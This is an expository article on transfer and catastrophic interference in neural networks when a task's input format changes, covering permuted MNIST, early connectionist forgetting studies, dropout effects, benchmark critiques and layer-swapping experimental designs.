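# Transfer and interference in continual learning: whether a network keeps old representations when the input format changes

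## What can a network keep or lose when the same task arrives in a new input format?

Continual learning is the ability to learn new tasks without losing old ones. In artificial neural networks, earlier learning can make a later task easier, which researchers call transfer, and the later task can damage what the network learned before, which they call interference. A task's *input format* is the way its content appears in the inputs. A *format change* is a switch to a new input format while the underlying task stays the same or nearly so, for instance when the pixels of every image are put in another order or the same sentences appear in another language. A format change can cause transfer and interference at the same time.

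*An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem with a learner who knows Spanish and starts on Italian. Because the two grammars are similar, the learner does not have to rediscover that verbs have a second person and can simply link the Italian word "sei" to a concept already linked to the Spanish word "eres". Learning Italian can damage the learner's Spanish in two ways. It may change the concepts themselves, so that neurons which used to handle verb conjugation now handle plural agreement and the Spanish grammar is lost. Or the concepts may survive while the Spanish words lose their links to them, so that the network still represents the second person of "to be" but "eres" no longer activates it. The learner fails a Spanish test in both cases, but recovery is much easier in the second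 because the grammar is intact and only the vocabulary has to be relearned.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer holds adjustable numbers called weights. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a further list b, and passes the result through a fixed function f, so that its output is h = f(Wx + b). That output is the input of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A loss L measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples, and each update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

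w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute the gradient, works back from the output layer to the input.

To analyze a format change, it helps to divide the network into three parts, so that output = readout(core(encoder(x))). The *encoder* turns raw inputs into internal codes. In an image network it is the first layer, and in a language model it is the input embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The *core* computes on those codes, and the *readout*, the final set of weights, turns the result into an answer. In the Spanish case, the encoder holds the link from "eres" to its code, an *input-specific association*, and the core holds the grammar. Learning Italian by mapping "sei" to the same code is *representation reuse*, which could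 in principle leave the core and readout unchanged.

Unless the experimenter freezes some of the weights, however, every gradient descent update can change all three parts at once, so a network may learn Italian by changing its grammar to suit the new words.

### Four measures

Suppose a network learns a task in one input format, A, and then learns the same task in a new format, B. In this example, with invented numbers, the network needs 1,000 updates to reach 95% correct on A. After 100 updates on B, it gets 80% of B right, while a fresh network gets 50% after the same 100 updates. By the end of training on B, its score on A has fallen to 60%. It then needs 200 updates on A to reach 95% again.

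| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | score on B after learning A − score of a fresh network on B, with equal training | 80 − 50 = 30 points |
| Retention | score on A after learning B | 60% |
| Interference | score on A before learning B − score on A after it | 95 − 60 = 35 points |
| Savings | (updates to learn A at first − updates to relearn A) ÷ updates to learn A at first | (1,000 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = 80% |

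Forward transfer can be negative when earlier learning interferes with the new task. Savings, meaning faster relearning of task A, can be large even when retention is zero, because the weights may still hold information about A that no longer affects the output.

### What the four combinations look like from outside

The core may stay the same or change, and the old associations may survive or disappear, which makes four combinations. If the core stays the same and the Spanish associations survive, the network learns Italian quickly without getting worse at Spanish, so forward transfer and retention are both high. If the core stays the same but the Spanish associations disappear, the network learns Italian quickly but its Spanish performance collapses. It should relearn Spanish quickly, since it only has to reconnect Spanish words to codes that still work.

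The core can also change while the associations survive. "Eres" still produces the same code, but the later layers no longer treat that code as the second person. The network then fails at Spanish, unless the changed core happens to work for both languages. It may learn Italian slowly, because it is rebuilding its grammar, or fairly fast, if the old grammar is a good starting point for the new one. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the later layers had changed like this in their networks, which learned handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in two different ways. If the associations are lost too, little remains of the earlier training. The network learns Italian about as slowly as an untrained one would, and relearns Spanish barely faster than it first learned it.

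So a low score on Spanish is compatible with three of the four combinations. The speed of relearning only partly narrows the possibilities, because a network recently trained on Italian would learn Spanish quickly even if it had never been trained on Spanish, since the languages are similar. Distinguishing the cases requires extra control networks and an examination of the internal representations.

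### Catastrophic interference

The extreme form of interference came to researchers' attention in 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network arithmetic. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the set-up. The network had 28 input units, 12 for each of the two digits and four for the operation, followed by 50 hidden units and 24 output units for the tens and ones of the answer. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the problems together, the network learned them. They then tried teaching the problems in sequence. They first trained the network on the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no errors. After that, they trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a two.

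After a network had learned the ones addition facts, a single run through the twos cut its score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second run cut it to 30%. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the score fell to 20% within the first five learning trials, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. The input format did not change, since the digits kept the same coding, and the rule was addition both times. But the coding made the two sets easy to confuse. Three units stood for each digit, and neighbouring digits shared two of the three, so 1+5 and 2+5 had similar inputs but needed different answers.

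French contrasts the result with human forgetting in a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood. Their subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen ran a simulation closer to that design, and the network's memory of the first pairs again collapsed suddenly.

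Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the arithmetic experiment without the problems that the two sets had in common and saw the same fall, from 16 correct answers to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They then used the savings measure, which Hermann Ebbinghaus had applied to human memory in 1885, and retrained the network on the ones together with a new set, the threes. After three passes, the score on the ones had risen from 12.5% to 86.3%. This rise alone is weak evidence that the network remembered the ones, because over the first five passes it did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen. It did clearly better on the ones only over the first 25 passes. A control network that learned both sets from the beginning had equal difficulty with them, which suggests that the first network kept some memory of the ones. French notes that later work found that not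 all catastrophic forgetting is this shallow.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also thought that the strict blocks of training were to blame. They phased the twos, threes, fours and fives in gradually while phasing the ones out, and 35 passes after the network had last practised the ones, it still got 91% of them right.

### Why new data alone gives no protection

The schedule matters so much because the loss counts only errors on B while the network trains on B. An update that reduces those errors can ruin performance on A without raising the loss. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) point out in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that weights that solve the new task are not guaranteed to solve the old one.

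Even when one set of weights could solve both tasks, gradient descent on B may not find it. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1, and the weights (1, 0) achieve this. In task B, the input (1, 1) should give 0, but the current weights give 1. Both inputs are equally active, so gradient descent lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The output for B is then correct, but the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, but they fit B no better than (0.5, −0.5) does. Training would have reached them if it had also included the example from A.

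Rehearsal mixes old examples in with the new ones. French reports that every variant researchers had tried made the forgetting less severe. The method requires either the old examples or a way to produce substitutes for them.

How much a system forgets depends on the shape of its loss. Some learning systems have a training objective with a single best solution, so they end up in the same place wherever they start. Goodfellow and colleagues give the example of the support vector machine, a standard classifier. After training on task A and then on task B, it keeps nothing of A, and it gets old examples right only where the two tasks happen to be similar. Neural networks usually have many solutions to B, and the one they reach depends on where they started, so part of A can survive. French suspected that the loss surface along the way has "weight cliffs", where a small change to the weights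 destroys earlier learning. His evidence for this is indirect. It comes from an experiment in which tiny changes to a network's initial weights made huge differences to how long it took to learn, and that experiment did not measure forgetting.

### The stability-plasticity trade-off

Freezing all the weights would protect A, but then the network could not learn B. This tension between protecting what a system knows and keeping it able to learn is the *stability-plasticity trade-off*. The idea is older than the arithmetic experiment. In *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013), the neural modeller Stephen Grossberg traces the name "stability-plasticity dilemma" to his 1980 paper, and his attempt at a solution to 1976, when he had found that earlier models of category learning were unstable.

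Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asked how a system could achieve "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". One of his examples is close to a format change. An adult's hand-eye coordination seems fixed, but it adapts rapidly when the person puts on prism glasses that invert the view. Grossberg asked what stops a brain that can relearn so fast from doing so in response to every passing signal. In his answer, which Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) developed into a full model in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, a familiar input refines a category the system already has. An unfamiliar input sets off a search that can end in a new category, so it need not overwrite an old one.

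Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and *entrenchment*, or too much stability, at the other. People process words they learned early faster and more accurately than words they learned later, and some simulated networks show a similar advantage for early items. One explanation is that in older networks, whose units use an S-shaped function, early training pushes the units towards 0 or 1. The curve is nearly flat there, so even a large error barely changes the weights.

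French argues that catastrophic forgetting comes from the same feature that makes networks useful, a single set of weights shared by everything they learn. If a network learns Spanish and then Italian, the shared weights would let it use Spanish grammar to learn Italian, but they also let the Italian training disrupt its Spanish. Several early remedies reduced the overlap between representations by having each input activate only a few hidden units. This reduced forgetting, but the networks generalised less well to new examples.

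Larger size and broad earlier training seem to reduce interference. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more optimistic about large language models, concluding that scale and pretraining have substantially reduced interference in them but not eliminated it. Developers train these models in several stages on very different kinds of data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned before. Wider networks also forget less, partly because the updates for different tasks fall on sets of weights that overlap less.

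## What did the first pixel-permutation experiment show?

Goodfellow and colleagues built a version of the Spanish and Italian problem that a small network could learn. They used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, where the task is to name the digit. They applied the same random reordering of the 784 pixel positions to every image, creating a new task with the same ten answers. They called this "input reformatting", and later researchers call it *permuted MNIST*. A shuffled 7 looks like static to a person, but the shuffle discards no information, since anyone who knew the reordering could undo it.

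Both versions of the task benefit from the same representations, such as detectors for pen strokes and knowledge of how strokes combine into digits. Only the meaning of each pixel differs, so a network could reuse these representations by connecting new groups of pixels to its existing stroke detectors.

### The design

Every network had two hidden layers followed by a softmax layer, which outputs a probability for each digit. Goodfellow and colleagues compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, with SGD plus *dropout*. Dropout switches off a random selection of units each time the network sees an example, here about 20% of the inputs and half of the hidden units. At test time all the units are on, and their outgoing weights are scaled down to compensate.

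They combined each training method with four choices for the function f inside the hidden units:

- the S-shaped logistic sigmoid
- the rectifier, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise
- maxout, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums
- hard LWTA ("local winner takes all"), in which small groups of units compete and only the strongest one passes on its value

The experiment involved training 25 networks for each of the eight combinations, 200 in total for one pair of tasks. Each network had randomly chosen settings, including layer sizes, starting weights and learning-rate schedules.

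Each network trained on the old task until its error on held-out validation images had not improved for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The experimenters then restored the best weights and trained the network on the new task until its error on the old and new validation images combined had not improved for 100 epochs.

After every epoch on the new task, they plotted the network's test error on both tasks as a point, with one task on each axis. For each combination, they pooled the points from all 25 networks and drew a curve along their lower-left edge. This *possibilities frontier* shows the lowest new-task error that any of the networks reached at each level of old-task error.

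The frontier shows a best case because it includes only the best networks at their best moments, chosen after the fact using the old task's data. Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, object that a deployed system cannot choose its settings by looking at future tasks. This selection matters less for comparing dropout with plain SGD, since both got the same advantage, but it makes the curves understate how much an ordinary network would forget. Goodfellow and colleagues reported errors and network sizes but no learning speeds, so the experiment did not measure whether the old task made the new one faster to learn.

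They repeated the whole procedure on two other pairs of tasks. In the "similar" pair, the network judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, first for one product category and then for another, with the same input format for both. The "dissimilar" pair combined Amazon reviews with MNIST. To make these two tasks match, they kept only two of the ten digits and compressed the reviews from 5,000 input features to the size of an MNIST image. The pairs differ in their data, their difficulty and their number of possible answers, so comparing the frontiers cannot isolate the effect of similarity on forgetting.

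### Dropout helped, and the reason is still partly open

Dropout improved the combined performance for all four kinds of hidden unit on all three task pairs. The choice of hidden unit had a much less consistent effect. The sigmoid was the worst under some conditions and the best under others. Hard LWTA, which earlier work had recommended for reducing forgetting, was worse than every other unit except the sigmoid along most of the permuted-digit frontier when the networks trained without dropout.

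Goodfellow and colleagues expected dropout to help because it lets larger networks train well. A smaller network may have only enough capacity for one task. In a search on ordinary MNIST, the best rectifier network with dropout had 56% more parameters than the best one without it. An earlier version of the paper attributed dropout's success largely to network size, but the later version makes this claim more cautiously. On the dissimilar pair of tasks, dropout improved performance even though it made the best network smaller for most kinds of hidden unit, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

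In *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020) trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on five permuted versions of MNIST in a row. After all five, accuracy on the first version was 60.6% with plain SGD and 88.2% with dropout. The dropout networks remembered more but learned the last version slightly less well, reaching 89.9% against 92.4%. They also counted how often each first-layer unit was active. Without dropout, almost every unit was active for every version, whereas with dropout many units were active for some versions and silent for others, and the pattern for the first version was much the same after training on the fifth. They argue that dropout pushes units towards being fully on or fully off, which divides the network between the tasks. Part of the gain may instead come from the learning rate, which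 fell after each task only in the dropout networks.

### Did the first layer really stay the same?

The networks handled both formats reasonably well, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not think they did so by mapping new pixels to old concepts. They plotted the first-layer weights of the best network and saw no noticeable change in what the units appeared to detect. They inferred that the higher layers had changed to cope with "a relatively arbitrary projection of the input".

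This could happen because an unchanged first layer still responds differently to different shuffled images, even though its responses no longer correspond to strokes. The later layers could learn to use these responses. The encoder would then stay fixed and the core would change, which is the opposite of what a learner of Italian would ideally do.

The evidence for this is thin, though. As written, the paper compares the weights at the end of training on the old task with the weights at the start of training on the new task. No training happens between those two points, so the weights could not have changed in any relevant way. Goodfellow and colleagues probably meant the end of training on the new task, but the paper does not say so.

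Even on that reading, the comparison covers one network, which they chose because it had the lowest combined error on the two tasks. Such a network still does well on the old task, so its first layer is more likely than most to have stayed intact. They also judged the change by eye, which can miss small changes in many weights that add up. If an image has 100 bright pixels of value 1 and training raises each of the matching weights by 0.01, the unit's total input rises by 1. That could be enough to turn the unit on, while the picture of its weights looks almost the same.

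Goodfellow and colleagues did not run direct tests that intervene on the network, such as freezing one layer during training on the new format or restoring a layer's old version afterwards.

### A solution that keeps every concept always exists

The task itself does not require the later layers to change. If x is an image's list of pixel values, the shuffled image is x′ = Px, where P is a *permutation matrix*, a table with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its transpose Pᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged, undoes the shuffle, so PᵀPx = x.

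The first layer of the trained network computes f(W₁x + b₁). Now replace its weights W₁ with W₁Pᵀ and give it the shuffled image:

W₁Pᵀx′ + b₁ = W₁PᵀPx + b₁ = W₁x + b₁

The first hidden layer produces the same numbers as before, so every later layer does too, and the network is as accurate on the new format as on the old one. In effect, each unit in that layer has the same weights as before, with each weight moved to its pixel's new position.

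For example, suppose an image has four pixels, listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. A vertical stroke on the left is (1, 0, 1, 0), and a horizontal stroke along the top is (1, 1, 0, 0). The network has two rectifier units, each with bias b = −1. The first detects the vertical stroke with weights (1, 0, 1, 0), and the second detects the horizontal stroke with weights (1, 1, 0, 0). The vertical stroke gives 2 − 1 = 1 in the first unit and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second, so its code is (1, 0). By the same arithmetic, the code for the horizontal stroke is (0, 1).

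The new format puts the old pixels in the order third, fourth, second, first. The vertical stroke becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), which is a diagonal, and the horizontal stroke becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). Reordering the weights the same way gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for the vertical detector and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the horizontal one. The table lists the two units' outputs with each set of weights.

| Image | Format | Pixels | Output with old weights W₁ | Output with rewritten weights W₁Pᵀ |
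|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stroke | old | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Horizontal stroke | old | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Vertical stroke | new | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Horizontal stroke | new | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The rewritten weights work perfectly on the new format, and the later layers need no change. The concepts of "vertical" and "horizontal" are intact, but neither unit responds to the old images any more, just as a learner might keep the idea of the second person but forget the Spanish word "eres".

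The network can avoid this if it has spare units. With four units, for example, two can keep the old weights and two can have the rewritten ones. An old image then activates only the old pair and a new image only the new pair, as the last two columns of the table show. The next layer has to treat the new vertical detector like the old one, which it does if both have the same outgoing weights. The later layers then stay the same, and both formats work.

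Using separate detectors for each format means that ten formats need ten times as many units as one. A single unit could instead use the sum of the weights for both formats, but then the weights meant for the other format would add noise to its response to each image. In a real network with 784 pixels, separate units would not be completely inactive for the wrong format either.

The derivation proves that a solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it, because nothing in the loss favours leaving the later layers alone. In *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019), however, researchers at Cambridge and Sydney found a network that did keep its readout. It was a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number, and its training penalises moving weights that earlier tasks had determined precisely.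 They trained it on ten permuted versions of MNIST, with two hidden layers of 100 units. It used only 11 units in the second hidden layer, and the output weights of those units did not change between versions. The hidden layers were undoing the shuffles, while the readout classified digits the same way throughout.

This result is a counterexample to any general claim that networks handle new formats by rebuilding their upper layers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because this network was penalized for changing and trained for 800 epochs. It also shows only that the readout stayed fixed; the second hidden layer may have changed. Widening the first hidden layer from 100 to 250 units raised average accuracy from 93% to 95.5%, which fits the idea that each format needs its own detectors.

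By the derivation above, a network can solve permuted MNIST by rearranging its first layer, so the task does not require it to relearn everything, though networks may well do so in practice. *SingularClip* (2026), which proposes a way to keep networks able to learn, still describes permuted MNIST as requiring a network to relearn its entire representation. It contrasts this with tasks that only reassign the labels, which a network can solve by rearranging its final layer.

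### Why shuffled digits are no harder for a fully connected network

The networks in these experiments were *fully connected*, meaning every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun et al. (1998) pointed out that such a network doesn't use the layout of its input, so any fixed order of the pixels leads to the same outcome.

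The rewriting trick explains this result. Two untrained networks can be identical except that one sees normal images and has first-layer weights W₁, while the other sees shuffled images and has weights W₁Pᵀ. They produce the same outputs and make the same errors. For a normal image, the first-layer gradient is dxᵀ, where d lists how strongly the loss depends on each unit's total input. For the shuffled image it is d(Px)ᵀ = dxᵀPᵀ, the same gradient with its columns reordered. After every update, the second network's first-layer weights are therefore still the first network's in shuffled order. If the experimenter draws the starting weights independently from one random distribution, W₁Pᵀ is exactly as likely a starting point as W₁, so on average a network learns shuffled images as well as normal ones.

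Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove that applying the same pixel permutation to every image does not change how well a randomly initialized fully connected network learns. The proof covers SGD and Adam, a popular training method that adapts the step size for each weight. Every permuted version of MNIST is therefore equally hard for a fresh network. The result does not apply to a network that has already learned one format, because its weights are no longer random with respect to the pixels. If a network learns its second version faster or slower than its first, the difference must come from its history.

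A *convolutional* network does depend on the pixel layout. Each first-layer unit sees only a small patch, such as 5 by 5 pixels, and units at different positions share the same weights, so an edge detector works anywhere in the image. This design relies on neighbouring pixels being related. A shuffle scatters each edge across the whole image. The network cannot adopt the rewritten weights W₁Pᵀ, because they would no longer fit in a small patch or repeat from place to place.

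In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained both kinds of network from scratch on three sets of images, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Images | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, shuffled | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
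| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

Shuffling the pixels did not affect the accuracy of the fully connected networks. The convolutional networks lost little accuracy on digits but a lot on photographs, and they always did worse than the fully connected networks on shuffled images. They still stayed far above chance, because images of the same class resemble each other even after the shuffle. Because convolutional networks do worse on shuffled images, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), which trains networks on hundreds of permuted versions of a dataset in a row, uses no convolutional layers.

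### From a test of reuse to a scoreboard

It is easy to make any number of versions of permuted MNIST, all equally hard, so researchers soon began using it to compare methods for preventing forgetting. They train a network on a series of versions, often ten, and report its average accuracy on all of them at the end. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) lists nine papers that used permuted MNIST this way. Average accuracy does not measure whether the network reused its concepts, which was the original question.

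The scores also depend heavily on the size of the network. One of the best-known methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* collects published results on ten versions, in which EWC scores 97% with two hidden layers of 2,000 units and 84% with two layers of 100. It concludes that the benchmark mainly tests capacity, and recommends small networks and at least ten tasks. Not all later work has followed this advice. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (November 2026) uses thirty permuted versions as its main benchmark, with three hidden layers of 2,000 units and a separate set of outputs for each version.

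With only two formats, there may be almost no forgetting to prevent. Pfülb and Gepperth tested several kinds of network on nine image datasets and found no catastrophic forgetting on two-format tasks with any of them. On MNIST, a plain fully connected network without dropout got 99% on the two formats together. When the same kind of network learned five of the digits and then the other five, it got 49% on all ten, about what it would get if it knew only one half. They used small learning rates for the second task, which probably reduced forgetting. Still, the original experiment used only two formats, so it was a mild test of forgetting.

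*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) noted that researchers kept adopting permuted MNIST despite the complaint that it causes less forgetting than other benchmarks. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) argues that simple baselines can solve the unrestricted version, and proposes a harder one that limits how much old data a method may store and replay. The complaint matters less when researchers use permuted MNIST to measure how quickly a network learns each new version, as *SingularClip* does, because it helps there that the versions are equally difficult.

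Farquhar and Gal give the most detailed criticism. They consider fully shuffling the pixels suitable for the 2013 question about concepts, but "an unrealistic best case scenario" for continual learning. Real new situations tend to look confusingly like old ones. For a Mars rover, the equivalent of a permutation would be having all its sensors randomly rewired every time it reached new terrain.

They also propose that when a new digit resembles an old one, the network confidently gives the old answer, and the error produces a large gradient that overwrites what it had learned. A shuffled digit doesn't resemble anything the network was trained on, so its predictions are uncertain and the gradients are smaller. To test this, they trained networks on one task and measured the entropy of their predictions early in training on the next, where low entropy means high confidence. The entropy was 0.003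 when the networks moved from digits 0–4 to 5–9, and 0.453 when they moved from normal to shuffled digits. Over 100 runs, the gradients in the final layer were also much larger at first in the split-digit case.

Confidence probably does not explain the whole difference. The gradient for each output is p − y, where p is the probability that the network gives to a digit and y is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The absolute values of these errors add up to 2 when the network puts all its probability on a wrong digit, and still add up to 1.8 when it gives every digit 10%. Another cause may be that the errors on split digits all point away from 0–4 and towards 5–9, while the errors on shuffled digits cover all ten answers and partly cancel out.

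How well these methods appear to work depends on the benchmark. EWC and variational continual learning, a Bayesian method, both do well on permuted MNIST. Farquhar and Gal then tested them on the digits in five successive pairs, using one set of ten outputs and without telling the network which pair an image came from. Both methods completely forgot every pair except the most recent. Making the penalty in the variational method up to 1,000 times stronger did not significantly help.

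## How can an experiment tell reuse of old representations from memory of old inputs?

Most experiments on format changes use an *A-B-A design*, in which researchers train a network on task A, then on task B, and then test it on A again. Accuracy alone leaves several explanations open, so researchers learn more if they control exactly what the two tasks share and intervene on the trained network, for instance by replacing one of its parts with an earlier copy.

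### Learning pairs of words

Psychologists were controlling what two tasks share long before the first studies of catastrophic interference. Barnes and Underwood's study with syllables and adjectives was a *paired-associate* experiment, in which people learn one list of pairs and then another. The experimenter measures how easily they learn the second list and how well they remember the first. Psychologists call the first list A–B, where A is the first member of each pair (the stimulus) and B is the second (the response).

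If the first list contains "dax–regal" and "mib–sunny", the second list can take four forms:

| Design | Second list | What changes | Equivalent for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| C–B | zop–regal, fet–sunny | the stimuli | a new input format |
| A–C | dax–wooden, mib–narrow | the responses | the same inputs with new answers |
| C–D | zop–wooden, fet–narrow | both | an unrelated second task |
| Re-paired | dax–sunny, mib–regal | only the links | the same inputs and answers in new combinations |

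In 1949, the psychologist Charles Osgood reviewed the published results and found that the effect of similarity depends on whether the stimuli or the responses are similar. If only the stimuli change, learning each list helps people with the other, and the benefit shrinks to about zero as the new stimuli become unrelated to the old ones. If only the responses change, the lists interfere with each other, though less when the old and new responses have similar meanings. Osgood drew these results as a surface whose horizontal axes are stimulus similarity and response similarity and whose height is the amount of help or harm. The height is zero when the stimuli are unrelated, whatever the responses are.

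According to this surface, a completely unfamiliar input format should neither help nor harm. But the pairs in these lists are arbitrary, so a person who learns "dax–regal" learns no rule that could apply to "zop". The surface therefore doesn't account for anything like the core of a network. Osgood applied it only to experiments where we know where the similarities are, and cited a student learning French and Spanish at the same time as a case where we don't.

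Measuring only forward transfer can miss interference with earlier learning, as Bugelski's experiment in Osgood's review shows. Bugelski taught people pairs such as "toc–nem" and then three more lists. One group's new lists reused the old stimuli ("toc–rul"), and the other group's did not ("cos–rul"). Both groups learned the new lists about equally well. But when they went back to the first list, the group that had reused the stimuli did markedly worse, while the other group still did better than before.

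### Separate and shared input units

Two input formats can use separate (*disjoint*) input units or share the same ones. Two vocabularies with no words in common are disjoint, and so are the inputs in a study of how people and small networks learn the locations of plants. Normal and shuffled images share input units because both formats use every pixel position.

With disjoint inputs, it is possible to prove where the forgetting happens. Consider a linear network with two layers of weights, whose output is y = W₂W₁x. The inputs are *one-hot*, which means that each word has its own input unit, set to 1 when the word appears and 0 otherwise. W₁x is then simply the column of W₁ that belongs to the word, and this column w is the word's internal code. If t is the correct answer, the error is e = y − t and the loss is L = ½‖e‖². The gradients are:

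∇L for W₁ = W₂ᵀe xᵀ

∇L for W₂ = e wᵀ

The first gradient contains xᵀ, which is zero for every word except the current one. Training on new words therefore gives a zero gradient to the old words' columns, so their codes don't change. Any forgetting of the old words must come from changes to W₂, which both vocabularies share.

The second gradient determines how much an old word suffers. With step size η, one update on a new word changes W₂ by −ηe(w_new)ᵀ, so the output for an old word changes by

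−ηe (w_new · w_old)

The damage is proportional to the overlap between the two codes. In an invented example, the code for "eres" is (1, 0), the output weights are (1, 0), and the correct answer for both "eres" and "sei" is 1. The code for "sei" starts at (0.6, 0.8), which gives an output of 0.6 and an error of −0.4. After one update with a step size of 0.5, the code for "sei" becomes (0.8, 0.8) and the output weights become (1.12, 0.16). The output for "sei" is now 1.02, close to the correct 1, but the output for "eres" has moved from 1 to 1.12 although its code is unchanged. If "sei" had started at (0, 1), with no overlap, this first update would have left the output for "eres" at 1. So a new word can disturb an old word with the same meaning while the new word's code is moving toward the old one's.

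With only one layer of weights, disjoint inputs cause no forgetting at all. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived where gradient descent ends up in a linear network y = Wx:

W_new = W_old(I − UUᵀ) + BA⁺

Here A maps a few hidden variables to the new task's inputs, B maps the same variables to the correct answers, A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, and the columns of U span the directions that the new inputs use. In all other directions, the weights keep what they had learned. Old inputs on separate units lie entirely in those directions, so the network's outputs for them do not change.

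The same argument applies to the old columns of the first layer in deeper and nonlinear networks, because that layer's gradient always contains the factor xᵀ. But it assumes plain gradient descent. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, can change weights whose gradient is zero, and so can momentum, which carries over part of previous updates. A first-layer bias is shared by all inputs, so training on new inputs can change it. Some language models also use one table for both input embeddings and output weights, so training on new words can change the old words' rows.

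Permuted pixels lack this protection, because a weight from a pixel gets a gradient whenever the pixel is not black. Most pixels that have ink in normal images also have ink in some shuffled ones, so training on the new format can overwrite the stroke detectors as well as the layers above them.

### Swapping old and new parts

An experimenter can save one copy of the network after training on the old format and another after training on the new one, then combine parts from the two copies. In the tests below, the readout and core always come from the same copy.

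- **Old data, old encoder, new core.** A high score means that the new core can still use the old codes. If the complete new network has forgotten the old format, the fault is in its encoder.
- **Old data, new encoder, old core.** A high score means that the new encoder still turns old inputs into codes that the old core understands. Any forgetting then comes from changes in the core.
- **New data, new encoder, old core.** A high score means that the network learned to map the new inputs into its old codes. This is the most direct sign of representation reuse, because the old core had no training on the new format.

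The table gives invented scores for three networks that learn digits in two pixel orders, where guessing gets 10%.

| Test | Relinked network | Rebuilt network | Drifted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, complete old network | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| New data, complete new network | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Old data, complete new network | 40% | 40% | 95% |
| Old data, old encoder, new core | 95% | 38% | 12% |
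| Old data, new encoder, old core | 41% | 92% | 11% |
| New data, new encoder, old core | 94% | 14% | 13% |

The relinked and rebuilt networks have the same accuracy on both formats. The relinked network connected the new pixels to its old codes and lost the old connections. The rebuilt network kept its encoder and changed its core, as Goodfellow and colleagues suspected theirs had done. One could test their suspicion directly by running new data through the old encoder and the new core. If the first layer had stayed the same, that combination would do almost as well as the complete new network.

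With disjoint one-hot inputs and plain gradient descent, the encoder's codes for old words do not change. On old data, the old encoder with the new core therefore scores exactly as well as the complete new network, and the new encoder with the old core scores exactly as well as the complete old network. Because these two results are known in advance, only the swap on new data is informative.

The result also depends on where the experimenter divides the network. If a network needs two layers to undo a shuffle, a swap fails after the first layer but succeeds after the second. Repeating the swap after each layer shows where the old representations reappear, if they do.

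### When a swap fails but nothing is lost

The drifted network still handles the old format almost perfectly, but every swap reduces its accuracy to near chance. This can happen if the encoder and core change together. Suppose the encoder's code h changes to Rh, where R is an invertible matrix, and the weights of the core's first layer change from M to MR⁻¹. That layer computes MR⁻¹Rh = Mh, so the network's output stays the same. But the old encoder with the new core gives MR⁻¹h, which can be very different from Mh.

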